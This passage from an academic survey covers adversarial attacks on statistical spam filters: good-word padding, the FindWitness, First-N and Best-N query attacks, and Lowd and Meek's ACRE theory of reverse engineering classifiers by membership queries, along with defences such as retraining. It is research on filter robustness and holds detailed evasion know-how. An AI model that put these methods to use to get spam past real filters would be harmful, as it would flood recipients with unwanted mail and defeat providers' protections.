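The words were specific to one inbox, so a spammer would have to repeat the whole search for every recipient. "Berkshire" and "Marriott" were among them, and the programmer Tim Peters (2004), in the mailing-list thread *spam classification breaker*, guessed that Graham-Cumming had once gone to a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. Peters had occasionally seen an easier trick, in which the spammer sends the advertisement as a reply to something the target posted on a public mailing list and quotes the post in full. This gets past the filter but is more likely to anger the recipient than to sell anything. Graham-Cumming replied in the same thread with another shortcut. The filter rated about 40% of the uncommon words that appeared near his address on the web as purely legitimate.

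Later that year, Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested whether common English words work better than random dictionary words. They trained two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on public collections of 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. For each type and amount of padding, they made 1,000 versions of a short advertisement for anti-spyware software. CRM114 caught every one. Wittel and Wu suspected that it detected suspicious sequences of words in the padding. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", did much worse. The table gives the number of messages it labeled spam, unsure and legitimate, in that order.

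| Words added | Dictionary words | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped only a little. With 100 common words, 735 of the 1,000 versions still passed as legitimate.

In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, Tony Meyer (2004), a contributor to the SpamBayes mailing list, objected that Wittel and Wu's experiment took its spam and legitimate mail from different sources and used a test message with only two header lines, which deprived the filter of much of its usual evidence. Meyer then repeated the experiment. With a filter trained on the public collections, adding 100 common words got 781 of 1,000 messages labeled legitimate. With a filter trained on Meyer's own mail, none of 21,000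 padded messages was labeled legitimate, though many were labeled unsure. Training on a person's own mail therefore seems to have given better protection than training on the public collections.

### Guessing the words

If a large mail provider uses one filter for all its customers, the same words are good in every inbox. Lowd and Meek studied this case in their 2005 paper on good-word attacks. Their data came from Hotmail users who volunteered to label some of their messages as spam or legitimate. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages from before May 1, 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received the following week. Each filter had just under 290,000 features, mostly words from the subject line or body.

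They set both thresholds so that the filters marked 10% of legitimate mail as spam. A provider could not accept a rate nearly that high, but part of it reflected users' mistakes and disagreements about what spam is. They also briefly tried 5% and found the filters more vulnerable, as expected with a higher threshold.

To compare the filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled each one's weights so that the median blocked spam message had a gap of 1. A word with a weight of −0.01 then closes 1% of that gap, and a list of words whose weights add up to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through. They first tested passive attacks, in which the spammer guesses which words to add without feedback from the filter.

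An attacker's simplest guess at a good word is a random dictionary word. On average these words had positive weights, so adding them made a message look more like spam. Adding 132 of them would have doubled the median message's gap under naive Bayes, and 555 would have done so under maximum entropy. Following Graham-Cumming, Lowd and Meek attributed this to the fact that most mail was by then spam and much of it already contained random words. Suppose one spam message in ten contains 100 words drawn at random from a dictionary of 23,000. Each dictionary word then appears in about one spam message in 2,300 from this padding alone. A word that occurs in one legitimate message in 10,000 is therefore more than four times as common in spam, and naive Bayes gives it a weight of about +1.5 before rescaling.

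The second method is to use frequent words. Lowd and Meek took the most common words from Reuters news articles, from written and spoken English, and from the Usenet discussion groups of 1992. These words had only slightly negative weights on average, presumably because spammers use everyday words too. Half of the blocked spam would have needed between 845 and 2,110 added words to get through, depending on the source of the words.

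To correct for this, the third method ranks words by their frequency in ordinary English relative to their frequency in spam. Lowd and Meek took the spam frequencies from a public archive for April 2004 and left out words that never appeared there. The table shows how many words from each list would have got half of the blocked spam past the filter.

| Source of ordinary English | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
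|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet | 257 | 149 |

The fewest words needed against each filter, 112 and 149, came from different lists, and the best list for one filter was the worst for the other. A spammer with no feedback would not know which list to use. Spoken English would have been the safest choice, needing at most 256 words against either filter. These figures are all extrapolated from the average weight of the words on a list, and some exceed the number of words on the list.

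### Finding good words with test messages

An active attack uses feedback from the filter. Anyone with an account at the provider can send messages to that account and see which ones land in the spam folder. Each test is a membership query, because it reveals only the message's label.

If a filter blocks nearly everything, a spammer learns very little from Graham-Cumming's method of adding random words and waiting for a message to get through. Lowd and Meek solved this by first looking for a message close to the threshold, where a single word can change the label. Their procedure, FindWitness, starts with one legitimate message and one spam message. It changes the legitimate message into the spam message one word at a time, first removing the words that are not in the spam message and then adding the ones that are missing. It queries the filter after each change and stops when the label changes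 to spam. The last two versions differ by one word and lie on opposite sides of the threshold.

In the seven-word example filter, FindWitness starts from the legitimate message "thesis meeting regards", which scores −3.6. It removes the words one at a time, in order, giving scores of −2.0, −1.0 and −0.5, all below the threshold of 0. It then adds "pills" from the spam message "pills cheap", which raises the score to 1.5, and the filter flags the message. After four queries, FindWitness has found that an empty message passes and a message containing only "pills" does not.

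First-N then adds each dictionary word separately to the message that the filter just flagged. If the filter lets the result through, the word is good, and the search ends when it has found *n* words. Starting from "pills", the filter gives these results:

| Word added to "pills" | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| cheap | 3.0 | spam |
| linguistics | −0.9 | legitimate |
| meeting | 0.5 | spam |
| ok | 0.8 | spam |
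| regards | 1.0 | spam |
| thesis | −0.1 | legitimate |

For *n* = 2, the search takes six queries and finds "linguistics" and "thesis". It misses three other good words because none of them alone can close a gap of 1.5. If FindWitness had added "cheap" before "pills", the remaining gap would have been 1.0 and First-N could also have found "meeting". With hundreds of thousands of features, the flagged message is usually much closer to the threshold. If it is too far away, the spammer can start again with another pair of messages.

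Best-N looks for the heaviest good words. It also begins with FindWitness, but it goes through the dictionary twice, adding each word to the flagged message to find the good words and to the passing message to find the bad ones. It then adds the bad words to the flagged message one at a time and tests each good word against them. A good word that still gets the message through is heavier than one that doesn't. If too few good words pass this test to fill the list, Best-N keeps them all and continues with the lighter ones. If enough pass, it discards the lighter ones. It stops when it has *n* words or when ten bad words in a row have not narrowed the choice. In the second case, it fills the remaining places at random from the candidates.

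Suppose the example filter also gave the word "free" a weight of +0.6, so that the message "pills free" scores 2.1. Adding "linguistics" lowers the score to −0.3 and gets the message through. Adding "thesis" lowers it only to 0.5, and the message is still blocked, so "linguistics" is the heavier word. Using "cheap" instead of "free" would not have shown which word is heavier, because neither can offset it.

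Lowd and Meek ran each attack 100 times on each filter with a dictionary of 23,000 words. The table shows how many words it took to get half of the blocked spam through, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Most of Best-N's queries come from its two passes through the dictionary, which take about 46,000. Lowd and Meek suggested testing only the words with the best and worst frequency ratios, which would save many queries but might miss a few good words. The number of queries First-N needed varied widely around its average, and more than 60% of its runs found 100 words in under 1,000 queries.

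Researchers still use the same idea against newer spam filters. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) attacked six neural-network filters with methods that included adding whole legitimate sentences to spam. To choose the material, they sent single words to one of the filters, one query per word, and recorded the spam probability it returned. A spammer who sees only which folder a message lands in doesn't get that probability and would need a method closer to First-N.

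### Why the more accurate filter was easier to fool

Maximum entropy caught more unaltered spam than naive Bayes, but active attacks needed only about a third as many words to beat it because its largest good-word weights were stronger. On the rescaled measure, the best good word had a weight of −0.13 for naive Bayes and −0.63 for maximum entropy. Disguising the median message therefore takes at least eight words against naive Bayes, but two might be enough against maximum entropy.

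This probably follows from how the two methods learn. Naive Bayes counts overlapping evidence several times, so a typical spam message gets a high score from many words, and no single word matters much by comparison. Maximum entropy fits all the weights to the labels together and can rely heavily on a few informative words. That makes it more accurate on ordinary mail, but a spammer who finds those words needs very few of them.

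In a passive attack, the spammer has to guess which good words will get a message past the filter and may not find them. Maximum entropy was harder to beat than naive Bayes in these attacks with three of the four frequency-ratio lists. Lowd and Meek pointed out that the frequency ratio is very similar to the calculation naive Bayes uses for its own weights, so words chosen this way work better against naive Bayes. When the spammer could send queries, maximum entropy was the weaker filter.

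Lowd and Meek also trained a maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. The attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. An even stronger penalty might have made the filter harder to beat but less accurate on unaltered mail.

Later experiments confirmed that accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) compared eight linear filters that were about equally accurate without an attack. Their attacker knew all the weights and could change a limited number of words in each message by adding good words or disguising bad ones. Every change counted equally toward the limit, so the attacker started with the words that had the largest weights. After 30 to 50 changes, depending on the filter, all the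 spam got through, but some filters deteriorated much more slowly than others. The most robust was a logistic regression filter with 20,000 features. Using the same collection of mail, *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) found that filters with more evenly spread weights resisted attack better because the attacker had to change more words.

### Hiding or blurring the answers

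Graham-Cumming argued that active attacks are easy to defeat by denying spammers any feedback, including from web bugs and mail server error messages. This works well for a personal filter but is harder for a provider that uses one filter for all its users, since a spammer can open an account and check its spam folder.

A provider could instead make its filter deliberately mislabel some messages. Lowd and Meek concluded that this would defeat their algorithms as written, but not a spammer who adapts them. If the filter gives the wrong label 10% of the time, independently for each query, the spammer can send every test five times and use the majority answer, which is wrong less than 1% of the time. The spammer then needs five times as many queries, while 10% of everyone's ordinary mail ends up in the wrong folder. Adding errors only near the threshold would do less damage to ordinary mail,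 but the spammer could then use inconsistent answers to recognize messages near the threshold, which is what FindWitness is designed to do.

Filtering out messages that contain lists of unrelated words doesn't work for long either, because a spammer can search the web for ordinary paragraphs that contain many of the good words and paste those in.

### Retraining

The only effective defense that Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. Once many spam messages contain a good word, a retrained filter no longer treats it as a sign of legitimate mail.

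To test this, they split their 10,000 test messages in half. In the first half, they added words to each spam message, chosen at random from a list of 1,000 that First-N or Best-N had found, until it got through. If 100 words were not enough, they left the message unchanged. They added this half to the training data, duplicating the altered messages to give them more weight, and tested the retrained filters on the second half. The table shows how much less spam each filter blocked under attack than it had originally blocked with no attack. A negative number means it blocked more.

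| Attack | Naive Bayes, before retraining | Naive Bayes, after | Maximum entropy, before | Maximum entropy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-N | 62.52% | −0.02% | 99.76% | −0.30% |
| Best-N | 87.22% | −1.38% | 99.94% | 0.15% |

Retraining almost completely removed the effect of both attacks, and the filters did no worse on unaltered spam. But the altered messages in both halves used the same word lists, so the filters had already seen the words they would face, and the spammer could not search for new ones after the retraining. Lowd and Meek called the experiment preliminary and wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that Learners can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists. They also chose the number of duplicates based on results on the test data, which may have made the outcome look somewhat better.

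### Judging the parts of a message separately

Good words work because a linear filter adds everything up, so enough innocent text can offset any amount of incriminating text. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, tried to prevent this by dividing each message into parts and flagging it if any part looked like spam. Their filter estimates the probability that each part is legitimate and multiplies the results:

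$$P(\text{legit}\mid\text{message})=\prod_j P(\text{legit}\mid\text{part }j)$$

If one part of a message has a 5% chance of being legitimate and the other has a 99% chance, the message's chance is the product of the two, about 5%. More good words can raise the 99% to nearly 100%, but this barely changes the product as long as all the added words end up in the second part.

The result therefore depends on how the filter divides the message. Jorgensen and colleagues tried four methods. The first cut the message in half. The second sorted its words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate groups according to their frequencies in the training data. The third and fourth derived two parts by comparing the message with an average spam message and an average legitimate message, the third by projection and the fourth by subtraction.

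They put 36,674 messages from a public collection in chronological order, training on one batch and testing on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam in each test batch and set every filter so that 90% of what it blocked was spam. The table gives the share of spam each filter caught.

| Filter | No words added | 500 words added |
|---|---|---|
| Parts: sorted words | 96.3% | 92.7% |
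| Parts: two halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Parts: projection | 93.8% | 60.7% |
| Parts: subtraction | 97.4% | 56.5% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

Half of the spam contained added words, so a result near 50% means that nearly all the altered messages got through. Only about 10% of the added words were among the 500 features the filters used.

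Sorting the words worked by far the best. The filter that cut messages in half was easy to defeat. Its result fell from 67.3% to 50.6% when Jorgensen and colleagues spread the good words throughout the advertisement instead of adding them at the end. They also tried a filter that ignored neutral and legitimate words. It was immune to the attack but caught at most 75.7% of the spam. Good words are useful evidence in ordinary mail, so a Learner that ignores them loses accuracy.

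In a harsher test, the spammer knew the training data and the filter's features and added every good word among them to all the spam. The filter that sorted words still caught 74.3% of the spam, while logistic regression, the support vector machine and naive Bayes each caught less than 6%. But nearly a quarter of the mail the sorting filter blocked was now legitimate, and Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes. They did not test disguised bad words, such as "p1lls". Sorting offers no obvious protection against these, because a filter cannot put a word it doesn't recognize in the spam-like group.

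The method's main advantage is that the filter doesn't need to see attacked messages in advance. Jorgensen and colleagues confirmed that retraining helps, and found that adding as few as ten good words to each message in half of the training spam made most filters much more resistant. However, they stressed that this works only if future attacks use the same words.

### Attackers who do not optimize

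Dalvi and colleagues assumed the cost of each change in their game, whereas Lowd and Meek measured how many words and queries an attack on a filter trained on real mail would take. Against naive Bayes, switching from First-N to Best-N means the attack needs 30 fewer words per message but about 59,000 more queries, or nearly 2,000 for each word saved. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the size of the mailing. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries reasonable for a word list that gets 10 million messages through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

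Dalvi and colleagues assumed that a spammer gains 20 for each delivered message and loses 1 for each added word. On those assumptions, disguising the median blocked message with Best-N would lose the spammer 9 against naive Bayes and earn 11 against maximum entropy, before the cost of queries. None of these studies measured how many sales a spammer loses by adding a word, so the monetary value of each added word is still a guess.

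The spammer in these experiments also follows simple rules instead of solving an optimization problem. First-N takes the first good words it finds, and in the retraining experiment the spammer adds words at random until the message gets through. Against the example filter, First-N produces "pills cheap linguistics thesis", which has a cost of 1.7, compared with the minimum of 1.3.

That inefficiency can help the spammer against a Learner who expects the best possible disguise. Dalvi and colleagues' improved filter flags "pills cheap linguistics ok", the disguise that takes the least effort. "Pills cheap linguistics thesis" is not the least-effort disguise of any message, so its score stays at −1.0 and it gets through. Retraining would eventually catch both, since it requires no theory of how spammers choose words, but the Learner must first receive and label some of the altered messages.

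First-N and Best-N are not guaranteed to find the smallest set of words that will disguise a particular message. In their other 2005 paper, Lowd and Meek asked how many queries an attacker needs to get provably close to that minimum.

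## Reverse engineering a classifier by queries (Lowd and Meek, 2005)

First-N and Best-N find words that get spam through, but a spammer who uses them cannot tell how far the disguise is from the best possible one. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek looked for attacks with a guaranteed limit on that distance. They called the task adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE) and asked for which classifiers an Attacker can solve it with a reasonable number of queries.

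### The ACRE problem

A classifier *c* labels each item *x*, a list of *n* feature values, as 1 (positive) or 0 (negative). The Attacker knows the type of classifier, such as linear, but not the specific classifier. It starts with one positive item *x*⁺ and one negative item *x*⁻. For a spammer, these are a message the filter blocks and a message it delivers, both easy to obtain. The Attacker can then submit any item as a membership query and see its label.

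It also has a cost function *a*(*x*), which gives every item a number of zero or more. The higher the number, the less useful the item is to the Attacker. The minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, is the lowest cost of any item that the classifier labels negative:

$$MAC(c,a)=\min_{x:\,c(x)=0}a(x)$$

A negative item with exactly this cost is an instance of minimal adversarial cost, or IMAC. Finding one is sometimes too hard, so Lowd and Meek also defined a larger set, which contains every negative item whose cost is within a factor *k* of the minimum:

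$$k\text{-}IMAC(c,a)=\{x:\ c(x)=0\ \text{and}\ a(x)\le k\cdot MAC(c,a)\}$$

A set of classifiers is ACRE learnable under a set of cost functions if some algorithm finds an IMAC for any classifier and cost function from those sets. The number of queries must be polynomial in *n* and in the description lengths of *c*, *x*⁺ and *x*⁻. Those lengths matter because a weight with many digits takes more queries to measure. If the algorithm always finds a member of *k*-IMAC instead, the set is ACRE *k*-learnable.

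With the seven-word example filter, a spammer who can only add words to "pills cheap", at a cost of 0.1 per character, has a MAC of 1.3, the cost of adding "linguistics" and "ok". The disguise that costs 1.9 is within a factor of 1.5 of the MAC. Dalvi and colleagues' Attacker would also compare the cost with the gain from a delivered message and might give up. The ACRE Attacker always looks for the lowest-cost disguise that gets past the filter, and can decide afterwards whether to use it.

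Lowd and Meek named three differences between this problem and established theories of learning. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a learner receives random labeled examples and must, with high probability, produce a rule that makes few errors on further examples from the same distribution. In active learning, the learner chooses which items to have labeled, so that it needs fewer labels. An ACRE Attacker does not have to learn the whole boundary between positive and negative items, no probability distribution governs the items, and the measure of success is the Attacker's cost instead of an error rate.

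The difficulty therefore depends on the cost function as well as the classifier. If every item costs the same, the Attacker can send *x*⁻ without making any queries, however complicated the classifier is. An Attacker that has learned the classifier exactly needs no further queries for any cost function, because it can finish the search on its own computer.

For most of their results, Lowd and Meek used linear cost functions, which measure how far an item is from an ideal item *x*ᵃ:

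$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^a|$$

In spam, *x*ᵃ is the message that would sell the most. Each *a*ᵢ is greater than zero and gives the cost of changing feature *i* by one unit, so removing the product's name can have a higher cost than removing some other word. In a uniform linear cost function, every *a*ᵢ is 1, so the cost is the number of changes. This measure is crude because adding two words to "pills cheap" has the same cost, 2, as deleting both words and sending an empty message, which sells nothing. Lowd and Meek accepted the loss of realism because uniform costs made some problems tractable.

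### Filters made of logical rules

Some classifiers are safe from any efficient attack of this kind. Suppose every feature is Boolean (present or absent) and a filter blocks every message except two, *x*′ and *x*″. A logical formula can express this rule in a length proportional to *n*. The Attacker starts with *x*″ as its negative item, but *x*′ has the lowest cost. Each query about any other message returns "positive" and rules out only that message, so the Attacker must either guess *x*′ or try exponentially many candidates. With 100 features there are about 10³⁰ possible messages. Settling for an approximate answer does not help if *x*″ has many times the cost of *x*′.

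The example also shows how different ACRE is from PAC learning. A learner that guessed "block everything" would be wrong about only two of the 2ⁿ messages, which would be nearly perfect if all messages were equally likely. But the guess would be useless to a spammer, who cares only about the two messages that the filter lets through.

Such a filter would be impractical for a mail service, and Lowd and Meek showed that the Attacker can learn simpler logical rules with few queries. A conjunction, for example, flags an item only if several conditions all hold. Suppose a filter flags messages that contain "pills" and "cheap" but not "meeting". The Attacker starts from a flagged message, "pills cheap ok", and reverses one feature at a time, restoring it before trying the next. Removing "pills", removing "cheap" or adding "meeting" gets the message through, so all three belong to the rule. Removing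 "ok" or adding "thesis" makes no difference, so those words don't. After *n* queries, one per feature, the Attacker knows the exact rule and can break whichever condition has the lowest adversarial cost. The same procedure, started from the negative item, works for disjunctions, which flag an item if any one of several conditions holds.

Monotone *k*-DNF formulas flag an item if it contains all the words in at least one of several groups of *k*. With *k* = 2, a rule might flag any item that contains both "pills" and "cheap", or both "free" and "money". The Attacker can test every possible group, which takes on the order of *n*ᵏ queries for *n* words. With 1,000 words, that is about 500,000 queries for pairs and 166 million for groups of three. Once the Attacker knows the rule, it searches all the items the rule doesn't flag for the one with the lowest cost.

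That last search makes no queries, so it does not count toward the limit, but it can still take a very long time. Under uniform costs and with *k* = 2, a spammer whose message contains many forbidden pairs wants to delete as few words as possible to break up every pair. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. ACRE learnability therefore limits how much information an Attacker must get from the classifier, but not the computing time.

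### Linear classifiers with continuous features

Many filters in use in 2005 were linear. Lowd and Meek began with linear classifiers in which every feature can take any real value. Their attacker measures the weights and then uses them to work out the best change.

The algorithm first runs FindWitness, the procedure from the good-word attacks, to find two items that differ only in one feature *f* but have different labels. This takes at most *n* queries. Since the labels differ, *f* must have a nonzero weight, and its sign follows from the fact that the positive item has the higher score. Lowd and Meek called such a pair a sign witness.

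Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged, so the Attacker can set the weight of *f* to 1 or −1 and measure the others relative to it. It adjusts the value of *f* by binary search until it has a negative item almost exactly at the threshold. It then moves *f* one unit away from the threshold, which gives a negative item with a gap of very nearly 1.

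Starting from this item, the Attacker does a line search on each of the other features, changing only that feature. It doubles the change until the label flips, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the flip. Suppose the label is still negative after a change of 2 units and positive after a change of 4, and halving narrows the flip down to 2.5. A change of 2.5 units then makes up a gap of 1, so the weight is 1/2.5, or 0.4. The number of queries for each feature grows only with the logarithm of the precision and of the ratio between the weights.

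This search would never end for a feature with a weight of zero, and it would take a long time for one with a very small weight. The Attacker can use its own costs to decide when to stop. If the ratio of a feature's weight to the weight of *f* is smaller than the ratio of their costs, then changing *f* has more effect per unit of cost, and the Attacker can treat the other feature's weight as zero.

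Once the Attacker has measured the weights, the lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, |*w*ᵢ|/*a*ᵢ, because changing any other feature lowers the score by less for the same cost. A final line search, starting from the ideal item, finds how far to change that feature. Because the measurements are not exact, the Attacker may pick a slightly worse feature, but it can make the extra cost as small as it likes. Lowd and Meek concluded that linear classifiers with continuous features are ACRE (1+ε)-learnable under linear cost functions, for any ε above zero.

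The example filter shows how much the Attacker gains from being able to change a feature by any amount. At 0.1 per character, "ok" lowers the score by 3.5 per unit of cost, more than any other word. If the filter counted repetitions and the spammer could add fractions of a word, about 4.3 copies of "ok" would close the gap of 3.0 at a cost of 0.86. Five whole copies would cost 1.0, compared with 1.3 when each word counts only once. But real quantities usually have limits. A fraudster cannot make a purchase of less than zero, for example. If the best feature reaches its limit before the label changes, the Attacker has to change others as well.

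### Words that are present or absent

Most spam filters of the time recorded only whether a word occurred in a message. Because each feature then has just two values, the Attacker cannot do line searches, and the weights are much harder to measure without them.

Lowd and Meek proved that even determining whether a given feature has a sign witness is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the NP-hard ones whose solutions are quick to check, and here two queries are enough to check a proposed witness. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target *t*. Each number becomes the weight of a feature, one extra feature gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the threshold is set at *t*. The extra feature can change a label only if the other features bring the score above *t* − 1 but no higher than *t*. Since the weights of those features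 are whole numbers, the ones that count toward the score must add up to exactly *t*.

For example, suppose three features have weights of 3, 5 and 8, and an extra feature has a weight of 0.5. If the threshold is 11, an item with the features weighted 3 and 8 scores 11 and passes, but adding the extra feature raises its score to 11.5 and the classifier flags it. If the threshold is 12, the extra feature never changes a label, because no combination of the other three weights adds up to 12. Anyone who could always tell these two cases apart efficiently could also solve the subset-sum problem efficiently.

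The Attacker can still evade the filter without knowing the signs of all the weights, because a feature that never changes a label is of no use to it. Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts with the negative item *x*⁻ and treats every difference from the ideal item *x*ᵃ as a change the Attacker has to make. It undoes any single change that is not needed to keep the label negative, and replaces any two changes with one new change if the label stays negative. It repeats these steps until neither is possible.

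Suppose a spammer who can only add words knows that "pills cheap thesis meeting ok" gets past the example filter. The message scores −0.3 and costs 3. Without "thesis" the score would be 1.3, without "meeting" 0.7 and without "ok" 0.4, so the spammer cannot drop any of them. The algorithm then tries replacing "meeting" and "ok" with a single word. "Regards" gives a score of 0.9, which is still too high, but "linguistics" gives −1.0. The new message, "pills cheap thesis linguistics", costs 2. No single word can lower the score by the required 3.0, so 2 is the MAC.

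Undoing changes would not be enough by itself. If the first message had contained 30 added good words that each lowered the score by 0.1, the spammer might have been unable to drop any of them, even though 2 other changes would have been enough. The replacement step prevents this, and Lowd and Meek proved that the algorithm never stops at an item with more than twice the minimum number of changes.

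The proof compares the changes that the current item and the lowest-cost item do not share. Let *G* be the part of the gap that these changes must close. Suppose the lowest-cost item has *m* changes of its own. Together they close at least *G*, so the best of them closes at least *G*/*m*. Now suppose the current item has more than 2*m* changes of its own. Each is necessary, so if the Attacker left one out, the rest would close less than *G*. The rest include at least *m* separate pairs, so at least one pair closes less than *G*/*m*. Replacing that pair with the best change from the lowest-cost item keeps the label negative and lowers the cost, so the algorithm would not have stopped.

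The argument depends on uniform costs. If some words had higher costs than others, a replacement that lowered the number of changes could raise the total cost. Lowd and Meek did not give a corresponding guarantee for Boolean features with unequal costs, such as when removing a product's name has a higher cost than adding "regards".

Every successful step lowers the cost by at least 1, and a full round of tests covers at most *n* single changes and on the order of *n*³ replacements. The total number of queries is therefore at most on the order of *n*⁴, which is polynomial but exceeds 10¹⁷ for a dictionary of 23,000 words.

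### How the attack did on real filters

To see how much effort the attack would take in practice, Lowd and Meek ran it against naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters trained on the same Hotmail data as in their good-word experiments. They counted each word the simulated spammer added or disguised as one unit of effort. The spammer could use one of three word lists: a dictionary of 23,000 words, the 1,000 of these most common in the training mail, or 1,000 chosen at random.

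They also reduced the number of queries the algorithm needs without giving up its guarantee. It does not retry changes that have failed, since they would fail later too. It also does not need to try replacing every pair of changes. If the spammer divides the current changes into pairs, at least one pair must be average or worse, so testing those pairs is enough. With an odd number of changes, a second division that leaves out a different change covers the remaining case. For a message with 23 changes, this reduces the number of pairs from 253 to at most 22. With 23,000 candidate replacements for each pair, the maximum number of queries in one round falls from about 5.8 million to about 500,000.

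Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and list. They knew the weights and every change had the same cost, so they could calculate the true MAC for comparison by making the most effective changes first. The table gives medians, with the maximum in brackets.

| Word list and filter | Changes | Cost relative to MAC | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, naive Bayes | 23 (723) | 1.136 (1.5) | 261,000 (6,472,000) |
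| Dictionary, maximum entropy | 10 (49) | 1.167 (1.5) | 119,000 (646,000) |
| Common words, naive Bayes | 34 (761) | 1.105 (1.5) | 25,000 (656,000) |
| Common words, maximum entropy | 12 (72) | 1.108 (1.5) | 10,000 (95,000) |
| Random words, naive Bayes | 31 (759) | 1.120 (1.5) | 23,000 (755,000) |
| Random words, maximum entropy | 12 (64) | 1.158 (1.5) | 9,000 (78,000) |

The median disguise needed between 10.5% and 16.7% more changes than the best one, and none exceeded the best by more than 50%, although the theorem allows up to 100%. Maximum entropy was again the easier filter to beat. Disguises against it took fewer changes, so the algorithm also had fewer pairs to test.

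The shorter lists saved about nine tenths of the queries. Against naive Bayes, however, the spammer had to change 34 words with the common words, compared with 23 with the dictionary. The ratio to the MAC is nevertheless slightly better for the common words, presumably because it compares each disguise with the best one that the same list allows.

These figures exclude the runs that could not start because the spammer found no sign witness, which were 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. The spammer could change only words in the message body, and in these runs other features, such as those of the subject line, decided the label. Lowd and Meek expected that a spammer could usually overcome this by also changing the subject line or by starting from a different pair of messages, but they tested neither.

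The ACRE algorithm's guarantee requires a spammer to make many queries. With the same dictionary, Best-N needed fewer than 70,000 queries on average against either filter to find a list of words that worked for many messages. The ACRE algorithm used more queries to disguise a single message. Lowd and Meek had designed it to be general and easy to analyze, and they referred readers to the good-word attacks for ways to save queries.

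### Known features, free queries and a fixed filter

The theorems assume that the Attacker can query any combination of feature values. Lowd and Meek called this an idealization, since the Attacker must know which features the classifier uses and be able to build an item with the exact values to be queried. They did not address this problem because they considered it specific to each application. In their experiment, the spammer could guess only some of the features, which caused some runs to fail.

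*Classifier Evasion* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) lists the difficulty of turning feature values back into an e-mail among the field's open problems. Several different e-mails can have the same features, and some combinations of feature values correspond to no e-mail at all. For example, if a filter has one feature for senders at universities and another for senders at companies, a query that switches both on for the same sender may be impossible to send. An algorithm that relies on such queries would have to use approximate ones instead.

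The ACRE model also puts no limit on queries except that their number must be polynomial. A mail provider might notice an account that receives 261,000 variations of one advertisement. Nelson and colleagues pointed out that making many queries takes resources and arouses suspicion, and that attackers respond by opening several accounts or slowing down. They treated the number of queries as a second cost to the Attacker and wanted realistic limits on it. A proof that some family of classifiers requires very many queries would then be evidence of security, whereas a polynomial upper bound such as *n*⁴ does not show that an attack is practical.

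The third idealization is that the filter stays the same throughout the attack. Lowd and Meek asked whether knowing how to defeat a classifier today would help tomorrow if its operator retrains it often. The filter may also change during a long search, so earlier answers may be out of date by the end. Nelson and colleagues noted that if the Learner retrains on the Attacker's queries and labels them all as positive, it may block the evasion but will also start to flag innocent items that resemble them. An Attacker could exploit this by deliberately sending harmless-looking queries, so the Learner needs a way to tell which queries are malicious.

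Randomized filters were another open case. Biggio, Fumera and Roli had proposed them as a defense, arguing that the Attacker would learn less from each answer. Nelson and colleagues replied that nobody had proved that evading such filters takes more queries. The Attacker's goal also needed a new definition, since an item may get through on one attempt and fail on the next. Nelson and colleagues suggested balancing the item's cost against its probability of success.

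Later research has looked for better attacks on one such defense, a random mixture of finitely many classifiers. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) showed that existing attacks on mixtures each lacked at least one of two properties a good attack should have, and introduced a new attack with theoretical guarantees for binary linear classifiers. Earlier tests with weaker attacks may therefore have made these mixtures look safer than they are.

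### Which classifiers are hard to attack

Lowd and Meek hoped their framework would lead to classifiers that are provably difficult to reverse engineer. But by 2010, according to Nelson and colleagues, researchers had established that learning a linear classifier's whole boundary takes no more queries than evading the classifier. An operator has a better chance of making reverse engineering difficult by combining several linear classifiers.

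A provider that runs two linear filters and blocks a message only if both flag it can reproduce the rule that blocks everything except *x*′ and *x*″. The first filter adds 1 to the score for every feature that differs from *x*′ and flags anything above 0.5, so it passes only *x*′. The second does the same for *x*″. Each filter would be easy to attack separately, but an Attacker who starts with *x*″ needs exponentially many queries against the pair in the worst case.

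Other combinations do not offer this protection. Suppose one linear filter checks the subject line, another checks the body, and the provider blocks a message if either flags it. A spammer who has one message that passes can run the Boolean algorithm on the subject line while keeping the body fixed, then run it on the body while keeping the subject line fixed. The adversarial cost of the changes to each part is at most twice the minimum for that part, so the total cost is at most twice the overall minimum.

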